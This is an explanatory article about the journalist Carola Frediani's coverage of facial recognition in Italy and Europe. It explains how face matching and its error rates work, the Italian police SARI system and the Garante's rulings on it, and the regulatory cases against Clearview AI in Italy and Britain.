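# Carola Frediani on facial recognition and AI surveillance in Italy and Europe

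## Who Carola Frediani was and how facial recognition works

Carola Frediani was an Italian journalist and digital security specialist who wrote about hacking, surveillance and rights online, and who founded the newsletter *Guerre di Rete* ("Network Wars"). She died on 3 June 2026, aged 51. One of her subjects was facial recognition, software that compares measurements of a face in one image with those of faces in other images. Her writing on it returned to three disputes, over SARI, the Italian police's automatic image recognition system; Clearview AI, a New York company that gathered billions of photographs from the web; and whether Europe should ban biometric surveillance in public places. Much of what she wrote rested on other people's reporting, so how she worked affects how far a reader can rely on it.

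### Career

Frediani came from Genoa and had a degree in literature. She started out there in 2000 at Totem, the agency of Franco Carlini, one of the first Italian journalists to cover the internet, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Farewell to Carola Frediani, pioneer of digital journalism*. She stayed for almost ten years, according to Personal Democracy's mid-career biography, *Carola Frediani*. In 2010 she co-founded Effecinque, an agency that produced digital content and experimented with social media. From 2015 to 2018 she worked at the Turin daily La Stampa, first on social media and then on digital rights, hacking and surveillance (Bassani, 2026, *Si è spenta Carola Frediani, voce di riferimento del giornalismo italiano*).

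In the summer of 2018, she left professional journalism after eighteen years. She became a cybersecurity awareness manager at the fashion retail group YNAP, then joined the global security team at Amnesty International's secretariat and later the information security department of Human Rights Watch. She wrote about SARI and Clearview on the side while working in security.

The obituaries agree on nearly all of this, but Basili (2026), in *Ciao Carola*, misdates Frediani's book *Guerre di rete* to 2018, the year the newsletter of the same name began. Nexa Center's *Guerre di Rete* (2017), a notice for a talk she gave in Turin on 13 September 2017, already lists it as her latest book, published by Laterza in 2017. Her other books include *Dentro Anonymous* (2012), on the hacker movement, *Deep Web* (2014), *#Cybercrime* (2019) and *L'inganno dell'automa* ("The Automaton's Deception", September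 2025).

### The newsletter and how she worked

*Guerre di Rete* began as a free weekly email. In *Trump tech policy*, published on 16 November 2024, Frediani (2024) told her more than 14,000 subscribers that she had never accepted sponsors or advertising and that she wrote the newsletter in her free time. Readers' donations helped pay for the wider project. A non-profit news site, GuerrediRete.it, opened in March 2022 in partnership with Cyber Saiyan, an association of cybersecurity professionals. In 2024 Frediani and the journalist Andrea Signorelli added *Digital Conflicts*, a twice-monthly English edition that mostly adapted the Italian text for readers abroad.

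Basili describes Frediani's method as "slow journalism", which means leaving the daily chase to others, checking, and trying to make sense of a story once several pieces of it are out. The clearest example on facial recognition is the issue of 1 March 2020, *Riconoscimento facciale e il vaso di Pandora* (Frediani, 2020), which covered the theft of Clearview's client list. She credited the Daily Beast for the news of the theft and BuzzFeed for the names on the list, and added a few small, specific points of her own. She recognised the company's lawyer, Tor Ekeland, as one of the best-known American defenders of hackers, which she thought few had noticed. Italy appeared in the leaked data, but she warned that nobody could tell whether this meant a trial, some early interest or a contract. She also included a fact from a government answer to a parliamentary question about the system that the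 Italian police already had.

The issue of 16 June 2025 shows the same habits at greater length, on spyware. WhatsApp had warned Francesco Cancellato, editor of the news site Fanpage, that someone had targeted him with a product of the Israeli company Paragon. Frediani (2025), in *Perché (il caso) Paragon è persistente*, went through the competing accounts in order of date:

- On 4 June Copasir, the parliamentary committee that oversees Italy's intelligence services, confirmed that both agencies had bought Paragon's spyware, Graphite, and that they had used it on two activists from a migrant rescue organisation. The committee ruled out that they had used it on Cancellato.
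- On 9 June Paragon stated that it had ended its Italian contracts because the authorities had turned down a technical check that it had offered.
- By the next day the committee had rejected the company's version. The services replied that they could not let Paragon's own software or staff into their systems.
- On 12 June Citizen Lab, a research laboratory in Toronto, reported forensic evidence of Graphite on the phone of a second Fanpage journalist, Ciro Pellegrino.

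Frediani pointed out that the committee's report gave no sign that anyone had checked for Pellegrino. She also relayed Citizen Lab's explanation that a lack of traces on Cancellato's phone proved little, because Android logs are patchy and the phone may overwrite them. She named no culprit, but closed by asking whether Meta, Apple and Citizen Lab could all be mistaken, or whether a foreign state was so eager to spy on Fanpage. Her wording makes it fairly plain which answers she found hard to believe.

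A newsletter of this kind is good evidence for some things. Each issue has a date, so it fixes what an attentive reader in Italy could know that week, which doubts were still open, and what Frediani herself made of it all. (The date is also the safer way to cite an issue. Those of 1 March and 8 March 2020 both bear the number 61, as the heading of Frediani (2020), in *Strumenti per la scuola a distanza*, confirms.)

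It is much weaker evidence for the underlying facts. When she summarised BuzzFeed's account of the leaked client list, she relied on BuzzFeed's reporting, so her summary doesn't independently confirm it. Summaries can also repeat a source's mistakes. In the March 2020 issue, Frediani passed on a suggestion from the news outlet Euractiv that Clearview might be violating Article 4(14) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. That article only defines biometric data. Article 9 restricts its use, and is the one a company could violate. The mistake does little harm to her point, but readers would have to check the legal claim against the regulation, just as they would have to check the client list against BuzzFeed's report.

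Frediani also chose what went into each issue, and she made her opinions plain. In the same issue, she called the Clearview affair so embarrassing that she hardly knew where to begin. Her later employers, Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, have both campaigned against biometric surveillance. This doesn't make her reports wrong, but police may have used the technology successfully without her reporting it.

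### How software matches a face

Biometric data come from a person's body or behaviour and can identify that person, such as data from a face or a fingerprint. A facial recognition system turns a photograph into biometric data and compares the result with others in four steps.

1. **Detection.** The software looks for regions of the image that contain a face. It locates points such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth, then rotates and rescales the face so that these points fall in standard positions.
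2. **Template.** A neural network converts the aligned face into a face template, a string of numbers, often several hundred of them. Developers train the network on many photographs of many people, adjusting it until two pictures of one person give similar strings and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones. A single number in the string usually has no plain meaning such as "width of nose".
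3. **Similarity.** The software compares two templates and computes a score. A common choice is the cosine of the angle between them: for templates *a* and *b*, the score is *a·b* / (|*a*| |*b*|), which comes close to 1 when the two point in nearly the same direction.
4. **Threshold.** The operator, or the vendor, picks a value *t*. If the score is *t* or more, the system reports a match.

The score measures how closely two images resemble each other, not the probability that they show the same person, even where a screen displays it as a percentage. Poor light, a turned head, a low-resolution camera or ten years of ageing can lower the score for two pictures of the same person.

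### One face or many, live or later

How the system uses the score depends on the task. Verification, or one-to-one matching, confirms an identity with a single comparison. At a passport gate, for example, the gate photographs the traveller and the software compares that face with the picture in the passport. In identification, or one-to-many matching, the software compares an unnamed face with every template in a database.

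Some uses are hard to classify as either checking a face against one record or searching many. In the March 2020 issue, Frediani described a trial at Rome's Fiumicino airport that let passengers on certain flights pass through without repeatedly showing their papers. The airport said its equipment captured facial features, temporarily stored document and boarding pass details, and deleted everything within an hour of take-off. That description could be of a system that compares the passenger with one stored record at each later checkpoint, or of one that runs a small search through the records of everyone enrolled that day.

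Identification can also be live or after the fact. Live identification compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watch list, a set of faces to be found. After-the-fact identification searches a database for a face from a recorded image, such as a still from a shop's security camera after a robbery. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, calls these "real-time" and "post". A live system has to compute a template for everyone who walks by, though almost none of them are on the watch list. An after-the-fact search usually starts with one face an investigator has picked out. The difference is smaller if the police run the software over days of stored footage, because it then processes the same crowd a little later.

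### Two kinds of error

A false match occurs when images of two different people score at or above the threshold *t*, and a missed match occurs when two images of the same person score below it. The false match rate is the share of different-person comparisons that produce a false match, and the missed match rate is the share of same-person comparisons that produce a missed match. Because scores for the two kinds of comparison overlap, raising *t* reduces false matches but adds missed ones, and lowering it has the opposite effect. A better algorithm or better pictures can reduce both errors at once.

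When a system searches a database of *N* templates with a false match rate of *f*, an innocent person's photograph will produce on average *N* × *f* false matches. A rate of one in a million would be very safe for a passport gate, but in a database of ten million faces it yields about ten wrong candidates per search.

The table below uses invented figures to work through a live case. A camera films 50,000 people in a day, and the system compares each face with a watch list of 1,000, making 50 million comparisons. Ten of the people filmed are on the list.

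| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False match rate per comparison | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 50 million |
| False alerts in the day | 50 | 1 |
| Listed people the system finds | 9 | 6 |
| Listed people the system misses | 1 | 4 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 15% | 86% |

Neither column is right for every use. Fifty wrong alerts may be tolerable if an officer can dismiss each one by glancing at two pictures, but much less so if each leads to a stop in the street. The choice also depends on how bad it is to miss someone on the list, which differs between a missing child and a shoplifter. Even at a fixed threshold, the false match rate can vary with age, sex and ethnic origin, so an average can hide a higher rate for some groups.

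Many after-the-fact systems skip the threshold and return a ranked list, such as the fifty most similar faces, for a human examiner to judge. This lowers the risk of missing the right person. But the system returns a full list even when the person in the picture is not in the database. Every face on it then belongs to someone else who looks similar, so avoiding a false match depends entirely on the examiner.

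### The EU rules in outline

Two EU laws from 2016 cover biometric data, and which one applies depends mainly on who is using the data and why. The GDPR, the general law, binds companies, schools, airports and most public bodies. Under the GDPR, a photograph counts as biometric data only when someone processes it by technical means that can identify the person, such as software that computes a template. Article 9 forbids using biometric data to uniquely identify people, with exceptions such as explicit consent or a substantial public interest laid down in law.

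Even where an exception might apply, the use must be necessary and proportionate. Frediani illustrated this with a French case. A regional government wanted to test facial recognition at the entrances of two schools, in Nice and Marseille. The French data protection authority, CNIL, objected that less invasive means such as badges would control access just as well, and that the pupils were minors. A court then annulled the region's decision in the first French ruling to apply the GDPR to facial recognition.

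When the police process data to prevent or investigate crime, the Law Enforcement Directive applies instead of the GDPR. Its Article 10 lets them use biometric data to identify someone only where this is strictly necessary and with appropriate safeguards. The processing must also be authorised by law, protect someone's vital interests, or involve data that the person has manifestly made public. A directive, unlike a regulation, must be implemented through national legislation, which Italy did in 2018 with Legislative Decree 51.

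## The Italian police system SARI

Writing about Clearview's leaked client list on 1 March 2020, Frediani noted that the Italian police and Carabinieri already had their own facial recognition system, SARI Enterprise. It searched the photographs in AFIS, the police database of fingerprints and identification photographs. In a recent reply to a parliamentary question, the government had said that AFIS held 9.8 million profiles, 2 million of them of Italians. By those figures, about four in five of the people the software could identify were foreigners, though Frediani did not comment on the numbers.

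SARI (*Sistema Automatico Riconoscimento Immagini*) has two separate parts, Enterprise, which identifies people after the fact, and Real Time, which identifies them live. The Interior Ministry bought both in 2017 from Parsec 3.26, a company in Lecce, according to IrpiMedia's *Lo scontro Viminale-Garante della privacy sul riconoscimento facciale in tempo reale*. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, accepted Enterprise in 2018 and objected to Real Time in 2021, before the police had put it to use.

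### Who is in AFIS

AFIS, the police fingerprint database, covers many people besides criminals. *Mettiamoci la faccia*, a March 2022 article in the State Police magazine *Poliziamoderna*, explains who is entered in it. Officers may photograph people under investigation, people they consider dangerous or suspicious, and people who cannot or will not prove who they are. They also photograph foreigners who apply for a residence permit, irregular migrants and asylum seekers. AFIS does not include photos from passports and identity cards. A foreigner can therefore be entered in AFIS just for applying to live in Italy legally, while an Italian citizen is normally entered after an encounter with the police.

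In EDRi's *Technologies for border surveillance and control in Italy* (2022), the Hermes Center, an Italian digital rights group, objected to this mixture, arguing that everyone in AFIS automatically becomes a suspect because each SARI search runs through all their faces. "Suspect" is a strong word for someone whose template the software compares and discards in a fraction of a second. But only people in AFIS risk a false match from Enterprise, so if those errors are spread evenly across the database, about four in five will affect foreigners.

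Published figures for the size of AFIS differ by millions, mostly because they are counts of different things. In 2019, ZDNet's *Face recognition* reported a total of 16 million mugshots. Laura Carrer, a journalist and researcher who has worked with the Hermes Center, gave a count of photographic records for 2022 in *SARI*, the Nexa Center's slides from November 2025.

| Source | What it counts | Total | Italians |
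|---|---|---|---|
| ZDNet, 2019 | Photographs | 16 million | Not given |
| Frediani, March 2020 | Profiles | 9.8 million | 2 million |
| Poliziamoderna, March 2022 | Different people | Over 10 million | Not given |
| Nexa Center, figures for 2022 | Photographic records | 18,460,372 | 3,289,196 |

The police make a new record each time they photograph someone, so one person can have several. The 2022 figures average a little under two records per person. Mistaking records for people can be very misleading. When the total of 16 million first circulated, Stefano Quintarelli, a technology expert and former MP, observed that it would correspond to about one in three adults in Italy. The database holds 2 million Italians, which is closer to one in twenty-five Italian adults.

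ZDNet's article also attributes nine million of the photographs to people whom the police had identified only once, and the other seven million to people they had stopped repeatedly. If AFIS held 9.8 million people, fewer than a million of them would then account for seven million pictures, nearly nine each. More likely, nine million were first records, one per person, and seven million were repeats. That would come close to the government's later figure.

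The proportion of foreigners is similar whether one counts profiles or records. Foreigners account for about 80% of profiles according to Frediani's newsletter and 82% of records according to Carrer's slides, which list 13.5 million records of non-Europeans and 1.7 million of other Europeans.

### How the documents came out

Frediani took her figures from a public parliamentary reply. Much of what else is known about SARI came from document requests. The journalist Riccardo Coluccini traced the facial recognition algorithm through an information request in *Tutta l'intelligenza (artificiale) nelle mani della polizia* (2018). The Hermes Center recalled in EDRi's *Chilling use of face recognition at Italian borders* (2021) that Wired Italia had reported the four-in-five proportion of foreigners in about 2019. The Hermes Center wanted the ministry to publish its evaluations of the algorithms,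 a breakdown of the faces in the database, and the number of searches.

Obtaining the number of searches took another three years. StraLi, an Italian organisation that brings test cases in court, first sent questionnaires to police headquarters, prosecutors and town councils, without success. In May 2024 it and the investigative outlet IrpiMedia sent formal information requests to more than fifteen regional offices of the forensic police. Giannini (2024) reports in *Law Enforcement and Facial Recognition Technologies in Italy* that the offices passed all the requests to the forensic police's central service, which refused some of them, saying disclosure could harm public order and safety. StraLi asked the ministry's transparency officer for a review, arguing that a count of searches reveals nothing about equipment, staff or tactics, and the officer agreed.

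The police ran 79,362 searches with SARI Enterprise in 2022 and 131,023 in 2023. According to Carrer's slides, they ran 181,705 in 2024, more than double the 2022 total and about 500 a day. Giannini had wondered whether officers used the system daily or only in a few niche cases, and these figures show daily use at the national level.

The search figures show little else. Giannini compared the 65% rise in searches in 2023 with a 5.5% fall in crime over the first seven months of that year, but police could have searched more often simply because they had more footage or more trained officers. Coluccini, Giannini and Sottile (2024) reported in *Il Viminale ci tiene all’oscuro su come e quanto usa il sistema* that Italy runs far more searches per thousand crimes than other European countries, but warned that the data were incomplete. The comparison also depends on how each force counts searches,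 since an officer who tries five stills of the same man may be recorded as making one search or five. The counts also don't show how many searches produced a correct name, how many produced a wrong one, or what happened to the people concerned.

### From a picture to a name

A SARI Enterprise search begins with an image, such as a frame from a shop's camera. Lorenzo Rinaldi, who ran the forensic police division that does this work, explained the procedure to Poliziamoderna. Investigators send the unedited, uncompressed file over an internal network. The forensic staff judge its quality and may improve it, for instance by reducing noise in a dark picture. The software then compares the face with those in AFIS and returns a list of candidates, each with a similarity score. Starting with the highest scores, an operator compares the faces using methods learned in training and decides whether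 any candidate could be the person in the image.

Even then, Rinaldi stressed, the result is "investigative" and not "forensic". It gives detectives a lead, which they can pursue by following the person or showing witnesses a picture, and is not meant to prove anything in court. He gave the example of sexual assaults on young women in the New Year's Eve crowd around Milan's Piazza Duomo. SARI picked out faces from the footage, a long investigation followed, and the victims later recognised the men.

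The police have a reasonable case for the tool. Cameras now record many crimes that once left no image, and nobody can search ten million photographs by hand. According to Blitz Quotidiano's *Come funziona il "cervellone" che ha scovato l'aggressore di Termini*, Enterprise can search that many in less than a minute, and it helped the police identify a suspect in the stabbing of a young woman at Rome's main station. The police rank its two recognition engines among the best in the world, based on tests by NIST, the American standards institute. Those tests don't measure how well the engines work on Italian street footage and AFIS photographs, and in 2022 the Hermes Center complained that no independent evaluation of that kind was public.

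Much therefore depends on the officer's check. *Spyware e giornalisti; il caso Assange* (Frediani, 28 June 2020) summarised a New York Times report on a case in which human checks had failed. In October 2018 someone stole from a shop in Detroit. In March 2019 a still of the thief from the shop's cameras was uploaded to Michigan's facial recognition database, and the software produced several possible matches. One was a photograph of Robert Williams, a Black man who had nothing to do with the theft. A security worker for the shop looked at the photographs and identified him. In January 2020 police arrested Williams at home in front of his family and held him for 30 hours. By the time they released him, the detectives had seen that he was the wrong man. Frediani noted that anyone could tell the two men apart with the naked eye.

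Frediani headed the item "Wrongly arrested by the computer", but quoted at length a comment that blamed people instead. Fabio Chiusi, a journalist and researcher at AlgorithmWatch, which studies automated decisions, was responding to a detective's remark that the computer must have made a mistake. He blamed whoever had decided to base an arrest on a tool he called imprecise, discriminatory and undemocratic. Frediani evidently thought Chiusi's argument worth hearing, but she presented it as his rather than her own.

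The case is directly relevant to Rinaldi's assurances because one of the follow-up checks he named is showing photographs to a witness. This check is weaker than it sounds because the software has already searched millions of faces for those most like the culprit's, so a witness who sees a likeness may only be confirming the resemblance the software found. Evidence that doesn't depend on appearance, such as a fingerprint, a phone's location or an alibi, is a much better test. A larger database makes the problem worse because it is more likely to include someone who looks very similar to the culprit.

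But Williams was not a close double. If the difference was as plain as Frediani wrote, a trained examiner should have rejected the match, and Italian operators do have training. One American arrest can't show how often they make mistakes. The lack of a known Italian case like Williams's doesn't show that they are accurate either, because, as Giannini observed, the public had learned of individual uses of SARI only from newspaper stories about its successes. Chiusi made a similar point about the United States, where experts had told the New York Times that such errors were already common but hard to discover.

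Giannini also described a case in which an Italian prosecutor seems to have used SARI for more than finding a lead. After a brawl in Milan, the prosecutor used the system to compare surveillance footage with faces linked to telephone accounts, presumably WhatsApp profile pictures, and cited the result in a request to hold a suspect before trial. A person can be detained after such a request, even though the result is not being used as evidence of guilt at a trial. The case also suggests that the police can use the software on pictures from outside AFIS.

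### SARI Real Time

Police can use the other half of SARI before any crime has been committed. As Garante Privacy's *Riconoscimento facciale* described it on 16 April 2021, officers set up cameras in a chosen area, load a watch list of up to 10,000 faces, and receive an alert when the software finds a match. The equipment is mobile and can also record the video.

Opponents first expected the police to use Real Time at demonstrations. Tommaso Scannicchio, a lawyer with the Italian Coalition for Civil Liberties and Rights, warned that people who felt watched might stay away from public events, according to ZDNet. By 2020 the ministry also wanted to use it to monitor migrant landings and related illegal activity. IrpiMedia found a tender to upgrade Real Time as a "tactical system" that would film these events and identify those involved. The budget was 246,000 euros, and the equipment had to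 handle at least two cameras and fit in a backpack, as EDRi reported from the same investigation. Documents that IrpiMedia obtained showed that the ministry was continuing with the project while the Garante had been waiting two years for answers about the system.

### Why the Garante accepted one and not the other

The Garante approved Enterprise in July 2018, concluding that it automated an existing search of an existing database and so needed no new permission. Officers had long been able to search AFIS by typing in a description, such as sex, eye colour and distinguishing marks, and Enterprise let them search with a picture. In a legal commentary, RPLT found this reasoning persuasive as long as the software "simply" did what an officer used to do by hand, since that would change the way the data was processed but not the kind of processing.

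That condition is open to doubt. A typed description of a brown-eyed man with a scar might return thousands of records and identify nobody, whereas a face template can put one name at the top of the list. The time each search takes also matters. When a search takes hours of an officer's time, the police keep it for serious cases, but when it takes under a minute they can run 181,705 in a year. The Garante could not have known that figure in 2018, but it could have foreseen a large increase, since speed was the reason for buying the system.

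Real Time had no earlier manual practice to compare it with. The Garante adopted its unfavourable opinion on 25 March 2021 and published it on 16 April (Carrer's slides misdate it to 2022). It objected that the ministry had not identified an adequate legal basis. Italy's decree on police data requires a specific legal provision before the police process biometric data, and none covered this system. The translated passages in *Italian DPA issues an Unfavourable Opinion on Facial Recognition* show that the Garante wanted rules that made the system's use predictable and did not leave it to its operators' discretion, so a sentence permitting "facial recognition" would not have been enough. A law would have to specify who can go on a watch list and when the police may switch the cameras on, and address the consequences of false matches and how well the software works on ethnic minorities.

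The Garante objected more broadly that Real Time, like any live system, would process the faces of everyone in view, including people at a political demonstration who are of no interest to the police. The ministry replied that it would delete those images at once. The Garante answered that the system would already have processed them by then, and that policing would have moved from watching particular individuals to the possibility of "universal surveillance".

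Part of this objection also applies to Enterprise, since each search compares millions of people who are not suspected of the crime in question. But Enterprise uses photographs the police already hold, and each search starts from a particular offence, while Real Time would draw in people the police have no record of, merely because they walked down a street. That difference seems to matter for an Italian passer-by, but to matter less for someone whose face is in AFIS because they renewed a residence permit.

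Carrer and Coluccini, who had both worked on the story, welcomed the opinion as a victory in *Italy wins*. Frediani did not mention it in *Quel video su Regeni*, her issue of 2 May 2021. The closest item there is a link to an article by Chiusi on the EU's proposed AI law, but it does not show what she thought of the Garante's reasoning.

### What false alarms would look like

Some illustrative numbers, which don't come from tests of SARI, make the Garante's worry about false matches easier to weigh. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that cameras scan 50,000 people in a day, but only five of them are on the watch list. The system detects 90% of listed people and wrongly raises an alarm for 0.1% of the others.

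- False alarms: 49,995 × 0.001 ≈ 50
- True alarms: 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 on average
- Share of alarms that are right: 4.5 / (4.5 + 50) ≈ 8%

If a system is wrong about only one passer-by in a thousand, about eleven of every twelve alarms would still be false, because almost no one who walks past is on the list. If the crowd included 50 listed people instead of five, nearly half the alarms would be right.

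The 0.1% is a rate per person, so with a full watch list of 10,000 faces it requires a false match rate of about one in ten million per comparison. At one in a million, the same crowd would set off about 500 false alarms, and fewer than 1% of all alarms would be right. A police force that fills the list because there is room on it will get more false alarms.

The police could fairly answer that an alarm is not an arrest. False alarms also matter less in small groups. If 200 people come off a boat, the 0.1% rate gives an average of one false alarm every five landings. The stronger objection to using the system at landings is that people just rescued at sea can't take another route to avoid the cameras.

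### The police's case for Real Time

After the 2021 opinion, the police still wanted Real Time to keep public order and for certain criminal investigations, and Rinaldi told Poliziamoderna in March 2022 that they were considering another request to the Garante. The article cited the EU's draft AI law, which would have allowed live identification to find victims of crime or respond to a terrorist attack, for example, with a judge's authorisation and within limits of place and time. Rinaldi also noted that Italy's new moratorium on facial recognition in public places let the police use it if the Garante approved.

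This reading of the opinion was fair up to a point, since the Garante had listed what a law should contain, which implies that some law could be good enough. But an exception to a moratorium only lifts one prohibition. It does not specify who belongs on a watch list or what happens to someone the system wrongly flags, so it is not such a law. In August 2026 the Council of Ministers approved a draft decree on police use of AI. Il Sole 24 Ore reported that the decree would require officers to stop live recognition immediately if a prosecutor had not authorised it.

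## Clearview AI and the faces taken from the web

SARI Enterprise normally finds only people whom the Italian police have already photographed, but Clearview AI can also find people the police have never photographed. The company copies pictures of faces from public web pages and sells police forces a search through them. Frediani had already written about Clearview before her issue of 1 March 2020, which led with the theft of its client list. The company had about 3 billion photographs at the time.

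### How the search works

Clearview's general counsel explained the system to a British tribunal in 2022, and the Upper Tribunal's judgment in *The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated* (2025) reproduces the findings. Programs known as scrapers visit web pages and copy the images they find. Clearview discards pictures without faces and keeps the rest, along with the page's address, any caption and, for social media, the profile's name and description. Its software computes a template for each face and stores similar templates close together, which speeds up searches.

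A customer then uploads a photograph of an unknown person. The software compares the face with the stored templates and returns up to 120 pictures in order of similarity, each with a link to its source. A green circle marks a very close likeness, and an amber circle marks a weaker one. Clearview leaves the customer to decide whether the pictures show the same person and to follow the links to find a name.

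Some systems always return a list of candidates, but Clearview's returns nothing if no stored face is similar enough. The similarity threshold has to be high because the database is so large, with an estimated 20 billion images by October 2022. At a false match rate of one in a million, each search would match about 20,000 pictures of strangers. Clearview scored above 99% in a NIST test, but that score alone doesn't show how many strangers appear in a search of the whole database.

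Clearview's database, unlike AFIS, can include a wedding guest or a child pictured in a school's online newsletter. Its pictures also reveal more than police photographs do. The British judges could learn about people's relationships, jobs, homes and drinking habits from sample results. The Garante found in its order against the company, *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Clearview AI* (2022), that Clearview keeps a picture even after someone has deleted the original or made it private.

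The tool's wide reach is also the best argument for it, because a police database can't help find a suspect the police have never encountered or name the victim in a video of child abuse. Clearview told the Garante that American police had promoted its product since late 2019, especially for child abuse investigations.

### The leaked client list

BuzzFeed obtained the stolen data, and Frediani reported its main finding that employees of more than 2,200 organisations in 27 countries had used Clearview. The organisations included the FBI, many local police departments, universities, the retailer Walmart, Bank of America and a casino company. She pointed out that this seemed to contradict Clearview's earlier claim that it sold only to law enforcement, mostly in the United States and Canada.

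Frediani cautioned that the 2,200 were not necessarily paying customers. Clearview gave free trials to individual employees, which explained both the high number and why some organisations seemed not to know that their staff were using it. She added drily that others might be pretending not to know. The Italian police users on the list may also have been on free trials.

Later evidence supports her caution about trials. In June 2021 Clearview told the Garante that European government agencies had held only a small number of trial accounts, and that it had closed them all in March 2020, the month of her newsletter. This is the company's own account, and a "trial" can include a lot of real use. British users ran 721 searches during theirs, between June 2019 and March 2020. No such figure is public for Italy. In September 2021 a privacy association asked the Garante to establish whether the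 State Police had used Clearview. The Garante's published order mentions the request but contains no finding on it.

### Why the Garante fined an American company

The Garante opened its case after press reports and sent Clearview its first questions in March 2021. Four individuals also complained that year. Three of them had asked the company what it held on them, and it had found three pictures of one, thirteen of another and nine of the third. EDRi's *Italian DPA fines Clearview AI for illegally monitoring and processing biometric data* gives much of the credit to a complaint that the Hermes Center filed with three other groups in May 2021, though the investigation had already begun.

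Clearview's main defence was that the GDPR did not apply to it. Under Article 3(2), the regulation covers a company with no base in the EU if its processing relates to offering goods or services to people there, or to monitoring their behaviour there. Clearview said it had no European customers and blocked European internet addresses. It argued that monitoring means following someone over time, whereas its search gives a snapshot of what is online, much as Google does. It also described itself as the supplier of a tool, and said its customers decide how to use it and must check the results independently.

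The Garante rejected all of this in its order of 10 February 2022. On the offer of services, it relied on the trial accounts, a Swedish decision about police use of the software, and Clearview's privacy policy. Until March 2021 the policy told European residents how to complain to their national authority. Clearview removed the references to European law between receiving the Garante's first letter and answering it.

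The Garante answered on monitoring that Clearview does much more than link to other people's pages. It computes templates, keeps its own copies and adds new pictures of the same face, so a search can return an archive showing how someone has changed over the years. The Garante also held Clearview responsible for building and running the database, whatever customers do with the results.

The monitoring argument is the stronger of the two. The trial accounts went to police forces, not to the people whose faces Clearview had collected, and had closed almost two years before the order, whereas the archive was still growing by then. The comparison with a snapshot looks even weaker given the British findings, which describe an alert that customers can attach to a photograph to learn when the scrapers copy another picture of the same face. Clearview has a point that storing a template is not what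 most people mean by watching someone, but it stores templates so that its customers can look people up.

Once the Garante had decided that the GDPR applied, most of the breaches were easy to establish. People who post a photograph are not agreeing to let a company use it for facial recognition. Clearview did not have their consent, and the Garante ruled that the company's interest in profit could not outweigh their privacy. Clearview had also processed biometric data without a valid exception, set no limit on how long it kept the data, and failed to inform the people concerned. It answered some requests for access late and incompletely. The Garante dropped a charge about automated decisions for lack of evidence, noting that Clearview's customers would make any such decisions.

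The Garante fined Clearview €20 million: €3.8 million for each of three GDPR articles it breached on the basic principles and lawfulness of processing, €2 million for each of four on information and access, and €600,000 for failing to appoint a representative in the EU. The GDPR would have allowed a larger fine if 4% of Clearview's worldwide turnover had exceeded €20 million, but the Garante had no turnover figures.

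It also ordered Clearview to stop collecting images of people in Italy, stop processing those it had, and delete them. This went much further than an earlier decision by Hamburg's regulator, which ordered the company to remove the numerical code for one man's face. According to a passage from Wired Italia, quoted in a mailing-list thread begun by Peyron (2021), *Una società di riconoscimento facciale dovrà cancellare i dati*, the weakness of that approach is that everyone else in Europe would have to file their own complaint.

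A general order to delete the data of everyone in Italy is harder to carry out, though. A face template doesn't record where a person lives, and Clearview estimated in January 2022 that only 2% of its images carried location data. After a legal settlement over Illinois, it blocked pictures with Illinois location data and stopped computing templates for images from sites with words such as "Chicago" in their web address. In Italy, the same method would miss an Italian's holiday picture on an American social network. To be sure of deleting everyone in Italy, Clearview might have to delete most of what it has. In the British case, it has argued that a deletion order could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). That may be true, but Clearview created the difficulty when it chose to collect everyone's pictures without first finding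 out whose they were.

### The unpaid fine and the British appeal

In 2021 Privacy International, a British campaign group, and others complained about Clearview in five jurisdictions. Regulators in all five found its conduct illegal, according to Privacy International's *Clearview and the long arm of the law*. Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* (2025) reported that by April 2025 the company had neither paid the Italian fine nor deleted the data. Guido Scorza, the Garante board member who had handled the case, was still working with the US Federal Trade Commission to notify Clearview officially. He hoped that an American judge could then enforce the decision, and regretted that no international convention existed for such cases. There seems to be no later report of a payment.

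In July 2026 the Garante fined Lusha Systems, an American data broker with no base in the EU, €2 million, again on the ground that the company monitored people in Italy. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Garante privacy* reported that Lusha kept people's professional details up to date over time, which the Garante considered tracking. The AI Act now also bans the untargeted scraping of faces to build recognition databases, but the ban does not by itself make it easier to enforce the law against a foreign company.

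Britain's Information Commissioner fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022, and the company appealed. In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal accepted that Clearview's processing was related to its customers' monitoring of people in the UK, but ruled that the Commissioner had no power to act because those customers were foreign bodies working on law enforcement and national security.

On 6 October 2025 the Upper Tribunal overturned that ruling. The judges held that the exclusion for matters outside EU law covers activities that member states have reserved to themselves, and that a private company cannot rely on it merely because it works for foreign police. They also held that automated collection and sorting can count as "monitoring" if someone may later use the data to profile people, even if nobody is watching at the time. Their view is close to the Garante's, but they reached it after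 much fuller argument from both sides.

The tribunal sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal to decide whether Clearview had broken the rules or owed the money, and in December 2025 Clearview obtained permission to appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The Court of Appeal heard the case on 19–21 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the grounds, relying on a written argument by Privacy International, which supports the Commissioner. Clearview denies that it monitors anyone itself, and would lose the whole appeal if the judges disagreed. It also denies that its work is related to its customers' monitoring, and argues that the law would not apply to that work anyway because Clearview serves foreign states.

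No judgment had been reported by early December 2026. If Clearview loses, it can still contest the breaches and the fine before the lower tribunal. If it wins, the Italian order will stand, because British courts do not bind the Garante, but Clearview will have a judgment on nearly identical wording to cite before an American judge.

### Face scans in American streets

By 2025 Clearview was concentrating on contracts with the US federal government. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations, had been buying Clearview's technology for years. On 2 November 2025, *OpenAI, giù la maschera e verso l'IPO* (Frediani, 2025) relayed a report by the American technology news site 404 Media that ICE was to spend millions of dollars on Clearview to find people it believed had assaulted its officers.

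404 Media had also examined videos of ICE and border officers scanning people's faces in the street with their phones. In some stops, the officers seemed to have little reason beyond skin colour for choosing the person. Frediani added that nobody knew which app the videos showed. 404 Media had earlier revealed that ICE had an app called Mobile Fortify, which searches 200 million images and returns a name, a date of birth and any deportation order. She did not suggest that this app used Clearview's database.

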